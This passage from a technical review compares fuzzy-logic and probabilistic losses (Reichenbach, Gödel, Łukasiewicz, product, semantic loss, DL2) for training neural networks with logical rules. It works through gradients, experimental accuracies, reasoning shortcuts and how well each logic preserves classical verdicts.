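The rule lowered the Logic Tensor Network's accuracy by 28 points. Imbalance can't explain this, because every unlabelled image was a six, so raising the conclusion was always the right correction. The starting point is a more likely cause, because the labelled data contain no sixes and so teach the network never to answer "6". If "9" has degree 0.9 and "6" has degree 0.001, the Reichenbach slopes are about −1 for the condition and 0.9 for the conclusion. With respect to the raw scores, they are about −0.09 and 0.0009, so training lowers the condition's score about a hundred times faster than it raises the conclusion's.

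Li and colleagues' remedy is to give each part of an "or" its own weight. The weights add up to 1, and training adjusts them along with the network, so the method can learn for each image whether to make the condition false or the conclusion true. Li and colleagues report 98.8% accuracy on the digit task, but Takemura and Inoue found that the same method recognised no sixes. Once the weights settle, all the weight of an "or" goes to the part that is easier to satisfy. The network therefore has to learn something about sixes before then, which may make the method sensitive to the training set-up.

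Takemura and Inoue's own method encodes the rules as matrices, and they credit its success to a one-to-one link between the network's outputs and the statements in the rules. NeurASP also has such a link but recognised no sixes either, so the link isn't enough. The choice of t-norm probably isn't decisive, since Takemura and Inoue's matrices compute "and" with the Łukasiewicz operator.

The problem doesn't always show up in accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two rules. One applies when the network puts most of the probability on even digits, and the other when it puts most on odd digits. Each rule should hold vacuously for about half the images. With Reichenbach, Łukasiewicz and Yager operators, one rule never held vacuously and the other always did, yet accuracy stayed at about 91%. The networks put most of the probability on the same group of digits for every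 image but often still ranked the correct digit first.

With the Gödel implication, both rules held on about 95% of images only because their conditions were false, even though this implication never lowers a condition directly. The conditions and conclusions used the same outputs, so correcting one also changed the other. When each condition concerned a single class instead, as in "if this is probably a cat, it should look more like a dog than a frog", the damage was clear from the accuracy, which fell from 63% to 13% with the Reichenbach implication.

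The simplest fix is to take the condition from a label, which training can't change. When the condition is exactly 1, all five implications equal the conclusion. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) had to replace a true-or-false condition with a graded one before they could compare implications. Without labels, one could strengthen the rule to "if and only if", so that denying "stop" on a red octagon becomes a violation. This works only if the converse is also true, which is roughly the case for stop signs but not for ravens. He and colleagues found that the stronger form didn't help when their set of rules was incomplete.

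### Sigmoidal implications

Van Krieken and colleagues propose passing the implication through an S-shaped curve, which is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle. For an implication I(a, c), the usual form is

((1 + e^(s/2)) × σ(s × (I(a, c) − ½)) − 1) / (e^(s/2) − 1)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and s sets the steepness. The other constants stretch the curve so that 0 still maps to 0 and 1 to 1. Their paper omits the minus sign in σ, which would turn the implication upside down, but Flinkow and colleagues print it correctly. A second parameter can move the steep part away from ½.

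By the chain rule, the curve multiplies both slopes of the original implication by the same factor, which depends only on the rule's current degree. At s = 9, the value van Krieken and colleagues use, the running example has a degree of 0.478 and a factor of about 2.3, so its slopes grow from −0.58 and 0.9 to −1.32 and 2.05. For a photograph without a stop sign, at degree 0.951, the factor is 0.15, and the slope of −0.98 shrinks to −0.15. With a very small s, the curve is almost a straight line and barely changes the slopes.

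The curve also flattens the slope near degree 0, where the rule is most badly violated and the factor is only 0.10. The log-product aggregator compensates by dividing each slope by the rule's degree.

He and colleagues point out that a sigmoidal implication is still biased under their definition, since multiplying a slope by a positive number doesn't change its direction. They keep the implication but change the weight of each image, either by dropping images whose loss is below a threshold or by squaring every loss. Squaring has much the same effect as the generalised mean error with p = 2, which Logic Tensor Networks already use.

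The table applies these remedies to the batch of 100 photographs, with Reichenbach as the underlying implication.

| | Share of the correction that lowers "stop" |
|---|---|
| Average | 91% |
| Log-product | 88% |
| Generalised mean error, p = 2 | 70% |
| Sigmoidal, s = 9, average | 66% |
| Sigmoidal, s = 9, log-product | 55% |
| Average, without the 95 low-loss photographs | 39% |

Dropping the low-loss images works best here because the two groups are far apart. He and colleagues tested it on photographs arranged as sums, with one labelled photograph per class, and accuracy rose from 19% to 86%. On a task with weaker rules, which only linked classes such as "shark" to broader groups such as "fish", accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

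### Implication in DL2

DL2 treats "if A then B" as "(not A) or B", so the slope for each part equals the other part's remaining violation. As with the Reichenbach implication, training pushes the condition toward false when the conclusion is badly violated, and pushes the conclusion toward true when the condition is clearly true.

Flinkow and colleagues go further in their later comparison and conclude that modus tollens is impossible in DL2. But their calculation writes "not x" as 1 − x, an operation that DL2 doesn't have and that would produce negative losses for x above 1.

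DL2's real weakness appears once "stop" drops below its cut-off, because the rule then holds and the loss is zero and flat. This helps with the 95 photographs without a stop sign, which no longer contribute to the correction. But if training has pushed "stop" below the cut-off for a photograph of a real stop sign, the rule provides no gradient to raise "red" or "octagonal", or to bring "stop" back up. Only labels can undo the mistake, and the sixes in Li and colleagues' experiment had none.

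## Which operators worked best in learning experiments?

Product operators have the best overall record in learning experiments, but the ranking can reverse when researchers change another operator in the formula, the weight of the logical loss or the kind of rule.

### One family throughout

An early broad comparison is the one that van Krieken and colleagues ran in 2020 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They kept the labels of 1% of the images and used the rest only through rules. One set of rules involved an extra output, "same digit", for pairs of images:

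- If x and y are both zeros, they are the same digit (and likewise for one to nine).
- If x is a zero and x and y are the same digit, then y is a zero (and likewise for one to nine).
- If x is the same digit as y, then y is the same digit as x.

The other set used an output for "the sum is nine":

- For every x there is a y such that their sum is nine.
- If the sum of x and y is nine, then x is 0 and y is 9, or x is 1 and y is 8, and so on up to x is 9 and y is 0.

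Training on the labels alone gave 95.2% accuracy on the test digits, with a spread of about 0.2 points. The table shows the accuracy when all the operators came from a single family, with S-implications used for "if ... then".

| Family | "Same digit" rules | "Sum is nine" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Gödel | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 95.2% (no gradient) |
| Yager, p = 2 | 77.7% | 95.2% (no gradient) |
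| Yager, p = 20 | 95.6% | 95.5% |

"No gradient" means that the logical loss stayed flat for the whole run, so the network learned only from the labels. Only the product family clearly beats training on the labels alone, but it falls to 94.8% on the "same digit" rules with its R-implication, Goguen. The comparison isn't quite even, because the product runs used a weight λ of 10 for the logical loss and the others used 1.

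Much of the product's lead came from its "for all", which these runs computed as a sum of logarithms. In a further experiment, van Krieken and colleagues kept each family's connectives but computed "for all" with either this log-product or the generalised mean error with p = 2. Gödel then reached at least 96.2%, Łukasiewicz at least 96.6% and the product at least 96.7%. This experiment also used plain gradient descent instead of the optimiser Adam, so the aggregators may not account for all of the improvement.

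### Mixing the families

Van Krieken and colleagues then dropped the requirement that all operators come from one family. Their mixed configuration used the log-product for "for all", the generalised mean with p = 1.5 for "there exists", Yager operators with p = 1.5 for "and" and "or", and the sigmoidal Reichenbach implication. They changed one part at a time:

| Part changed | Rules | Best | Worst |
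|---|---|---|---|
| "for all" | same digit | log-product, 96.3% | Łukasiewicz, 78.2% |
| "there exists" | sum is nine | generalised mean, p = 1.5, 96.9% | maximum, 95.3% |
| "and" with "or" | sum is nine | Łukasiewicz and Yager, p = 1.5, 97.0% | product, 20.3% |
| "if ... then" | same digit | Reichenbach, plain or sigmoidal, 96.3% | Gödel, 90.5% |

The ranking reverses in the third row. Łukasiewicz operators reach 97.0% when used for "and" and "or" in the mixture, although they gave no gradient on the "sum is nine" rules when they supplied every part of the formula. Product operators fall from 96.1% to 20.3%, and Gödel operators fall to 20.4%.

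Van Krieken and colleagues partly attribute this to the number of inputs, since the Łukasiewicz operator often has a gradient when there are only two. That explains why Łukasiewicz works here, but not why the product fails. They also suggest that the Yager "or" often reaches 1, after which it produces no further correction. This can't be the main reason Łukasiewicz works, because the network's probabilities for the ten digits add up to 1, so the Łukasiewicz "or" reaches 1 only if the network is certain of a matching pair.

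For example, suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. The network gives each correct digit 0.9 and every other digit about 0.01, but it wrongly rates "the sum is nine" as likely. With the product, "x is 3 and y is 6" has a slope of 0.9 in "y is 6", so training pushes the network to read the 5 as a 6. It also pushes the network to read the 3 as a 4, since 4 + 5 = 9. With Łukasiewicz, 0.9 + 0.01 − 1 is below 0, so the "and" is flat and training can only lower "the sum is nine", which is the actual mistake. The flat region makes Łukasiewicz work badly for "for all", but it is useful here because the rule then changes the digits only when the network already favours a matching pair.

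The product operators do this damage only if the truth value of "the sum is nine" is often wrongly high. The mixture's generalised mean and sigmoidal implication both make that more likely. The rule "for every x there is a y" is already true when the batch contains one partner for x, and the product family's "there exists" then has almost no gradient. The generalised mean with p = 1.5 gives a truth value of only 0.22 when a tenth of the pairs match perfectly, so training keeps raising "the sum is nine" for pairs that don't match. The sigmoidal implication weakens the opposing gradient because it is nearly flat where a rule is almost satisfied. The all-product run used neither operator, and it learned well.

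This explanation is likely but not established, because no run in the study separates these two causes. The 20% figure is consistent with it, since a network that classifies every image as one of two digits that sum to nine, such as 4 and 5, would get about a fifth of the digits right if it could still tell those two apart.

With plain gradient descent, the original mixture reached 97.7% on the "sum is nine" rules. With both sets of rules it reached 98.0%, the best result in the study. Van Krieken and colleagues cite a higher result, 98.9% with only 100 labelled images, for Ladder Networks, a method without logical rules.

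### When Goguen beats Reichenbach

*Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) used the same t-norm to translate both the labels and the rules. In one task, a digit classifier had 1,000 labelled images. Two other networks had to predict the last digit of a calculation on the digits in two images, one for their sum and one for their product. These two networks learned from 5,000 unlabelled pairs of images and rules such as "if x is 4 and y is 8, the last digit of the sum is 2". In the other task, a network divided sentences into phrases, and the rules specified which phrase labels can follow each other.

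The table gives accuracies for the digit task and F1 scores for the phrase task. The F1 scores are for training on 10% of the data and reflect both missed and wrongly marked phrases.

| | Digits | Sum and product | Phrases, labels only | Phrases, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, Kleene–Dienes | 95.0% | 87.3% | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| Product, Reichenbach | 95.1% | 76.9% | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| Product, Goguen | 96.3% | 88.0% | 79.5 | 80.1 |
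| Łukasiewicz | 95.8% | 75.9% | 76.5 | 76.8 |

Goguen comes first in every column here, tied with Reichenbach where there are no rules, although it did worse than no rules at all in van Krieken and colleagues' study. The rules probably explain the difference. In the digit task, the conditions concern digits, for which the network has labels, and the conclusions concern sums, for which it has none. Raising the conclusion is therefore usually the right correction. If the condition has degree 0.9, the conclusion has degree 0.1, and the loss is a negative logarithm, Goguen puts 90% of the correction on the conclusion and Reichenbach puts 50% there.

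On the phrase task, much of the product family's lead has nothing to do with rules. When trained on labels alone, where its loss is ordinary cross-entropy, it beats the Gödel family by 9 points. Adding the rules improves no family by more than 0.7 points.

The table also makes Gödel and Łukasiewicz look better than they would have without changes to the training. Training with Gödel operators was unstable, so Medina Grespan and colleagues trained first with the product and Goguen operators and then switched to Gödel. For Łukasiewicz, they replaced the "and" with a plain sum of the degrees, because the original "and" gave almost no gradient at the start. Łukasiewicz had scored best in their theoretical comparison of how well each family preserves the laws of classical logic, so that score was a poor guide to learning.

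They also tried a method that keeps the rules about sums and products out of the loss. They trained the digit classifier first, used it to label the pairs, and trained the other two networks on those labels. This works only because the digits in a pair determine its sum and product. With 5,000 labelled digits and product operators, the method raised the accuracy on sums and products from 90.8% to 92.2%.

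### How the weight of the logical loss reorders the logics

The experiments that Flinkow and colleagues published in 2023 show how much depends on λ. They trained image classifiers on reduced data sets with 10% wrong labels. The constraints had the form "if the network gives one class a probability of at least 10%, then it rates a second class at least as likely as a third". All the fuzzy logics used the product "and", so that only the implication varied. For each logic, they tried 15 values of λ from 0 to 10 and kept the one with the best combination of accuracy and constraint satisfaction. On Fashion-MNIST, the clothing images, this gave:

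| | Chosen λ | Accuracy | Constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 77.6% | 84.3% |
| DL2 | 0.6 | 77.9% | 89.2% |
| Reichenbach | 0.8 | 76.8% | 92.6% |
| Reichenbach on squared degrees | 1 | 76.9% | 95.9% |
| Gödel | 3 | 63.5% | 91.3% |
| Łukasiewicz | 4 | 64.6% | 97.3% |

Łukasiewicz satisfies the constraint most often, but it lowers accuracy by 13 points and uses a λ five times as large as Reichenbach's. DL2 has the highest accuracy. The best compromise is a variant of Reichenbach that squares both degrees, applies the implication and takes the square root of the result.

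Flinkow and colleagues warn that a badly chosen λ can make the Gödel implication outperform the logics that should do best. They couldn't find a way to choose λ that takes little compute. Accuracy and constraint satisfaction rose and fell irregularly as λ grew, and short training runs didn't reliably predict the results of long ones. On CIFAR-10, DL2 raised constraint satisfaction only from 48.7% to 52.2%, while Reichenbach reached 80.5%. They think a poor choice of λ is the most likely reason for DL2's weak result.

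### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly confirm that the product works better than Gödel and Łukasiewicz. They also examine where to put the logic, which matters at least as much as the choice of operator. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) compares two places for it when adding numbers made of digit images. With logic in the loss, the network predicts the sum itself, and the rules only penalise inconsistent outputs. With logic in the architecture, the network reads the digits and a fixed formula calculates the sum. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs for two-digit numbers.

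| | Logic in the architecture | Logic in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Gödel | 36.5% | 87.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | 0% | 83.1% |
| Probabilistic | 95.6% | 83.7% |

A network without any logic got 79.4%. The choice of operators changes the result by about five points when the logic is in the loss, but determines whether the network learns at all when the logic is in the architecture, because the formula then provides the whole training signal. With three-digit numbers, every version with logic in the loss fell below 4%, while the product in the architecture still reached 94.1%. The experiment gave the two losses equal weight, so tuning the weight λ might have helped the versions with logic in the loss.

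*Time to Reason* (2026) also makes the formula part of the model. It trained networks to recognise images using only labels for whether a whole sequence obeyed a set of rules, such as "if A occurs, B must follow". With two classes of image, networks using any of the three operator families recognised at least 94.9% of the images. With eight classes and four rules, networks using the product still recognised 89.2%, compared with 37.6% for Łukasiewicz and 19.9% for Gödel.

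In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue compared the t-norms on the addition of single digits, training on the sums alone. Digit accuracy was 91.7% with the product, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. A mathematically identical form of the product, which adds logarithms and then converts back, gave 90.5%, so a gap of about one percentage point between two operators may mean very little.

The Łukasiewicz operators worked well in this study, but with the architecture used in the DeepLog experiments, a network trained with them got only 0.9% of single-digit sums right. The difference may come from how the rules are written. A rule that joins "x is 2" and "y is 3" combines two outputs that both start near 0.1, where the Łukasiewicz "and" is flat and gives no gradient. In the rules that Takemura and Inoue print for a related task, one output stands for the whole pair of digits, and the label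 supplies another part of the "and". The truth degrees being joined can then add up to enough to give a gradient from the start of training.

### Fuzzy and probabilistic losses

The probabilistic alternative treats each network output as the probability that a fact is true. Semantic loss, the forerunner of DL2, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula is true. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of every combination of true and false facts that satisfies the formula, assuming the facts are independent.

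In the running example, the rule is true if the image shows no stop sign, or if all three facts hold. These two cases add up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.478, the same degree of truth that the product t-norm gives with the Reichenbach implication.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove that product logic and semantic loss always agree when no output appears in the formula more than once, but they can differ when an output is repeated. "If stop, then red, and if stop, then octagonal" is logically the same rule, but it mentions "stop" twice. Product logic now gives it 0.73 × 0.64 ≈ 0.467, while semantic loss still uses 0.478. For "red or not red", product logic gives 0.79 and semantic loss gives 1. Semantic loss uses the formula's exact probability, assuming the outputs are independent, so rewriting the formula in an equivalent form doesn't change the value. Takemura and Inoue nevertheless class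 semantic loss as a fuzzy method.

DeepProbLog computes the same kind of probability but builds the logic into its architecture. To find the probability that two digits add up to 3, it adds the probabilities of the pairs (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). The answer always follows from the digit probabilities, but the system has to run this calculation for every query. Semantic loss uses the logic only during training. The trained network runs without it, so it is as fast as any other network but may break the rules.

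Exact probabilities can be slow to compute, because n yes-or-no facts can turn out in 2ⁿ ways, which is over a million for 20 facts. Probabilistic systems usually avoid listing them all by compiling the formula into a circuit whose alternatives exclude each other. For example, "red or octagonal" becomes "red, or octagonal and not red", so its probability is 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.88. A system needs to compile each formula only once, but this can take a long time. Fuzzy logic skips this step and evaluates the formula as written.

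Whether the product logic is faster than a probabilistic method depends on the task. In *Time to Reason*, with four rules, the product logic took at most 0.07 seconds per pass through the training data. A probabilistic method called NeSyA took between 5 and 10 seconds and recognised images about as well or slightly worse. In the DeepLog addition task, the product logic was slower, taking 13.5 milliseconds per batch against 5.2 for the probabilistic version. The alternatives in that task already exclude each other, so the probabilistic version needs no compilation and can add their probabilities, while the product "or" has to compute a + b − a·b each time.

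Semantic loss uses exact probabilities, but it is still biased towards lowering the value of the condition in an "if ... then" rule. Each output appears once in "if raven, then black", so semantic loss has the same gradients there as product logic with the Reichenbach implication and the log-product.

### Does satisfying the rules mean learning the concepts?

In the eight-class task of *Time to Reason*, the Gödel networks classified 86.2% of the sequences correctly but only 19.9% of the images. A network can therefore be fairly good at predicting whether a rule holds without having learned what the rule's symbols refer to.

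A reasoning shortcut is an extreme case, in which a network satisfies every rule using the wrong concepts. According to Takemura and Inoue, Marconato, Teso and co-authors showed in 2023 that established systems are prone to such shortcuts. A small version of digit addition shows how they arise. The training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine how the network must read the images of 0 and 1. If it can use only the digits 0 to 4, the other two sums leave three possibilities:

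| | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut B | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Shortcut A gives 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, and shortcut B gives 4 + 1 = 5 and 4 + 2 = 6. Changing the t-norm can't rule these out, because a fully confident network outputs only 0s and 1s, and all t-norms give the same results on those values. Semantic loss can't rule them out either, because both shortcuts satisfy the rules with probability 1.

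Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on these four sums, then added 0 + 2 = 2, which leaves only the intended reading. They measured the share of digits that each system recognised:

| | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% |
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% |

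A shortcut would produce a score of 41.1%, because images of 0 and 1 make up about 41% of the test set and both shortcuts misread every 2, 3 and 4. The lower scores look more like failed training, or a fault in the set-up, than like shortcuts. Takemura and Inoue treat them as shortcuts too, and conclude that the fuzzy methods kept satisfying the constraints while learning the wrong digits. But any network that gets all four sums right must read 0 and 1 correctly, so it can't score much below 41%. A network that gave the same answer for every image would score about 19.1%.

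The matrix method reached 99.5% only after Takemura and Inoue also added 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. Neither sum was logically needed, since 0 + 2 = 2 had already excluded both shortcuts.

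## Can one logic call a formula satisfied while another calls it violated?

Training only requires a truth degree that rises as the network improves, but people also use truth degrees to judge whether a formula is satisfied. Badreddine and colleagues, for example, count a formula as true once its degree reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the stop-sign rule is satisfied under some operators and violated under others.

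The table gives the rule's degree on two images. The first is the running example, where the network outputs 0.9 for "stop", 0.7 for "red" and 0.6 for "octagonal". For the second, it outputs 0.6, 1 and 0.4. The last row shows the result of classical logic after rounding each output to true or false at 0.5.

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel, Kleene–Dienes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
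| Product, Reichenbach | 0.478 | 0.64 |
| Product, Goguen | 0.467 | 0.667 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Crisp rule | true | false |

On the first image, Kleene–Dienes gives max(1 − 0.9, 0.6) = 0.6 and Łukasiewicz gives 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4. The network classifies the second image as a stop sign that isn't octagonal, so the crisp rule is false, but only Kleene–Dienes gives the rule a degree below 0.5. Łukasiewicz gives the lowest degree on the image that obeys the rule and the highest on the one that breaks it.

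The error on the first image comes from a low "and", and the error on the second comes from a high "or". A t-norm never decreases when an input increases, so T(a, b) is at most T(a, 1) = a, and likewise at most b. Every t-norm is therefore at most the minimum of its inputs, and similarly every t-conorm is at least the maximum. As a result, an "and" can fail even when both parts pass, and an "or" can pass even when both parts fail.

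These errors aren't rare. Suppose two outputs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so both count as true. Their "and" falls below 0.5 in 21% of cases with Yager at p = 2, 39% with the product and 50% with Łukasiewicz.

### Rounding before or after the formula

With minimum for "and", maximum for "or" and 1 − x for "not", it makes no difference whether we round the outputs first or round the final degree, provided no output is exactly 0.5. The proof is by induction on how the formula is built:

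1. **Single output:** The two procedures are the same.
2. **Not:** 1 − x is below 0.5 exactly when x is above it.
3. **And:** min(x, y) is above 0.5 exactly when both x and y are.
4. **Or:** max(x, y) is above 0.5 exactly when at least one of them is.

None of these steps can produce exactly 0.5 from inputs that differ from 0.5, so the argument holds for formulas of any size. It also covers the Kleene–Dienes implication ("not a, or c") and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" over a finite batch.

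Daniele and van Krieken prove the same result for raw scores, where the sign of a score replaces rounding and zero replaces 0.5. They have to exclude the midpoint because negation leaves it unchanged. If 0.5 counted as true, "red" and "not red" would both be true when "red" has the value 0.5. In *Logic of Hypotheses*, Bizzaro and Daniele (2025) consider this a technicality, since a continuous output almost never equals the midpoint.

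Bizzaro and Daniele use the result to learn rules from data. A formula in their language can leave a choice open, such as whether stop signs are red or blue. Training gives each option a score. The method subtracts the average of the two highest scores from every score and applies a sigmoid, so exactly one option ends up above 0.5. If red scores 1.2 and blue scores 0.4, their weights are about 0.6 and 0.4. Rounding the weights leaves an ordinary formula about red signs, which classifies every input the same way as the trained model. With product or Łukasiewicz operators, the extracted formula could be less accurate than the model.

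The other families fail on very short formulas. Two outputs of 0.7 both count as true, but their product is 0.49, so the product "and" counts as false. The Łukasiewicz "or" of two outputs of 0.49 is 0.98, which counts as true although both outputs count as false. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three outputs of 0.34. Their Łukasiewicz "or" is fully true, so training has reached a global optimum and stops, although all three outputs round to false.

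The Gödel R-implication can also disagree with classical logic after rounding, even though it belongs to the same family as the minimum. If the condition is 0.4 and the conclusion is 0.3, it returns 0.3. All three values round to false, but "if false, then false" is true in classical logic. A sign that the network classifies as neither a stop sign nor an octagon would therefore count as a violation. The Kleene–Dienes implication gives max(0.6, 0.3) = 0.6, which rounds to true.

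Like the minimum, any t-norm that gives a result above 0.5 whenever both inputs are above 0.5 agrees with rounding when used with its matching t-conorm and the negation 1 − x. One example from the list by van Krieken and colleagues is the nilpotent minimum, which is 0 when a + b is at most 1 and min(a, b) otherwise. It is no easier to train with than the minimum, since its gradient is zero on half of all input pairs and nonzero for only one input on the rest.

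A fuzzy logic can disagree with rounding without being wrong. If the three outputs for the first image are well-calibrated probabilities of independent facts, the rule has a 0.478 probability of being true. The most likely combination, a red and octagonal stop sign, satisfies the rule but has a probability of only 0.378, while the three combinations that break it have a total probability of 0.522. The product therefore gives the probability that the sign on the road satisfies the rule. Rounding checks whether the network's classification satisfies it, which is what a crisp property of the network concerns.

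### How length changes the verdict

The same threshold for calling a formula satisfied becomes harder or easier to reach as the formula covers more instances. The table compares a batch of 100 images that each satisfy the rule to degree 0.99 with a batch in which 99 images satisfy it to degree 1 and one to degree 0.

| "For all" | 100 images at 0.99 | 99 images at 1, one at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | 0.99 | 0 |
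| Product | 0.366 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If a degree above 0.5 means an image obeys the rule, the first batch satisfies "for all" and the second doesn't. Only the minimum classifies both batches correctly, because the Łukasiewicz "for all" gives both 0 and the average gives both 0.99.

With the product, a batch of 68 images with a degree of 0.99 each passes, but a batch of 69 fails. With Łukasiewicz, batches start to fail at about 50 images. The same network could therefore pass at one batch size and fail at another, even if it treats each image the same way. For a batch of 10,000 equally good images to pass, each would need a degree above 0.9999.

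An average avoids this problem with size, but it can stay high when some instances fail. The generalised mean that Logic Tensor Networks use is stricter, but even at p = 6 it gives the batch with one total failure a score of 0.54. Badreddine and colleagues acknowledge that their "for all" may in effect mean "for some" at low p and "for most" at higher p.

With "there exists", the degree can be too high rather than too low. If each of 100 images has a degree of 0.01 for "stop", the statement "some image shows a stop sign" has degree 1 with Łukasiewicz and 0.634 with the product. The network classifies none of the images as a stop sign, and only the maximum, which gives 0.01, agrees with that.

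### How rewriting changes the verdict

In classical logic, we can replace a formula with an equivalent one without changing its truth value. The next table does this with the stop-sign rule on the first image.

| Wording | Kleene–Dienes | Reichenbach | Łukasiewicz | Gödel R-implication | Goguen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If stop, then red and octagonal | 0.6 | 0.478 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.467 |
| If stop, then red; and if stop, then octagonal | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.519 |
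| If not (red and octagonal), then not stop | 0.6 | 0.478 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.172 |
| Not stop, or all three | 0.6 | 0.440 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.440 |

Splitting the rule into two raises its degree under Goguen from 0.467 to 0.519, which changes the verdict from violated to satisfied. Replacing the rule with its contrapositive lowers its degree under the Gödel R-implication from 0.6 to 0.1. Under Kleene–Dienes, the degree stays at 0.6 in both cases, although other rewrites can change it. For example, "red" has degree 0.7, while the equivalent "red and (octagonal or not octagonal)" has degree 0.6. By the rounding proof, such rewrites never move a Kleene–Dienes degree across 0.5.

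Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, trace the problem to fuzzy operators following a formula's syntax rather than its meaning. Repetition is the simplest case. Marra and colleagues point out that if "b" has degree 0.3, "b and b" has degree 0.09 under the product. Likewise, a statement with degree 0.7 passes, but joining it to itself with "and" gives 0.49, which fails.

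Some software rewrites formulas automatically. The logLTN method of Badreddine and colleagues moves every "not" inwards before computing degrees, and with its operators this can change a formula's degree. If "red" has degree 0.7 and "octagonal" has 0.6, "not (red and octagonal)" would have degree 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. The rewritten formula, "not red, or not octagonal", has degree at most 0.4. It therefore counts as violated, which is the right crisp verdict, but a user who calculated the degree from the original wording would expect it to be satisfied.

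Mixing operators from different families breaks still more equivalences. According to *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), van Krieken's dissertation, the combination that worked best in experiments used logically unrelated operators and lost many equivalences. Losing them does little harm if the truth degree is used only as a loss, since the designer can try several wordings of a constraint and keep the one that trains best.

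Semantic loss doesn't depend on how the rule is written, which *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) derives from its axioms. But the rule's probability on the first image is 0.478, below 0.5, so semantic loss still doesn't match the result of rounding.

The exact probability can also be infeasible to compute. For a Sudoku puzzle, Ahmed and colleagues note that it requires summing over about 6.67 × 10²¹ valid grids. They instead compute the exact probability of each small constraint and multiply the results, as if the constraints were independent. During training, they find the pairs of constraints that depend on each other most and compute the probability of each pair jointly. If the stop-sign rule were split into two constraints, computing them jointly would raise the result from 0.467 to the exact 0.478.

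### Measuring how well tautologies survive

A tautology is a formula that is true in classical logic whether its parts are true or false, such as "red or not red". Medina Grespan and colleagues proposed testing fuzzy logics on tautologies. Their "consistency" score is the average degree of a tautology when every output is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With the Reichenbach implication, "if a, then a" has degree 1 − a + a², which averages 5/6, or about 0.83. The score measures how far degrees fall short of 1, not how often. Here, the degree is below 1 for every value of a except 0 and 1.

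Flinkow and colleagues later applied the test to more logics, using 22 tautologies:

| Logic | Average consistency | Tautologies that score 1 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.93 | 14 |
| Sigmoidal Reichenbach | 0.92 | 1 |
| Goguen | 0.87 | 10 |
| Reichenbach | 0.79 | 0 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gödel R-implication | 0.60 | 1 |

The last row uses an unusual definition of the Gödel implication. Flinkow and colleagues let it return 1 only when the condition's value is strictly lower than the conclusion's, so "if a, then a" gets degree a instead of 1. The usual definition also returns 1 when the two values are equal. With that definition, 16 of the 22 scores would rise to 1 and the average would become about 0.91. The Gödel R-implication would then fully preserve 17 tautologies, more than any other logic in the table.

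A logic's average is also a poor guide to its verdicts. Kleene–Dienes preserves none of the tautologies at degree 1, but by the rounding proof it never puts one below 0.5. Łukasiewicz has the best average, yet it gives the tautology "if red, then red and red and red" degree 1/3 when "red" has degree 2/3. The sigmoidal curve raises Reichenbach's average from 0.79 to 0.92, mainly by moving degrees away from 0.5. It leaves 0.5 itself unchanged, so it cannot change the verdict on a single implication.

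Medina Grespan and colleagues also report an average that can mislead. They measure how true it is that a conjunction of n statements is equivalent to itself. With the product and Reichenbach operators, the average score is about 0.70 for one statement and approaches 1 as n grows. They take this to mean that large data sets are essentially consistent with themselves, but the score rises because both sides of the equivalence become almost completely false. When outputs are spread evenly, a conjunction of ten statements has an average degree of truth of about 0.001.

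Assuming that truth degrees are spread evenly is harsh, because trained networks often give outputs near 0 or 1, where logics with continuous operators come close to classical logic. For example, at a = 0.99, "if a, then a" has a Reichenbach degree of 0.99. The Gödel and Goguen R-implications are exceptions, because they can change abruptly when both inputs are near 0. With a condition of 0.02 and a conclusion of 0.01, they give 0.01 and 0.5 respectively, although "if false, then false" is true in classical logic. Flinkow and colleagues treat consistency as only an indicator, partly because it depends on which tautologies one picks. They also can't compute it for DL2, which has no general "not" and starts from comparisons instead of truth degrees.

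### What a pass mark can mean

For formulas built from minimum, maximum and 1 − x, a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdict as crisp logic on the inputs evaluated. The degree of such a formula can't change by more than the largest change in any output, so the verdict holds as long as every output changes by less than the degree's distance from 0.5. The first image has degree 0.6, so the rule stays true there if every output changes by less than 0.1. A tiny change in the pixels could still change the outputs by more than that.

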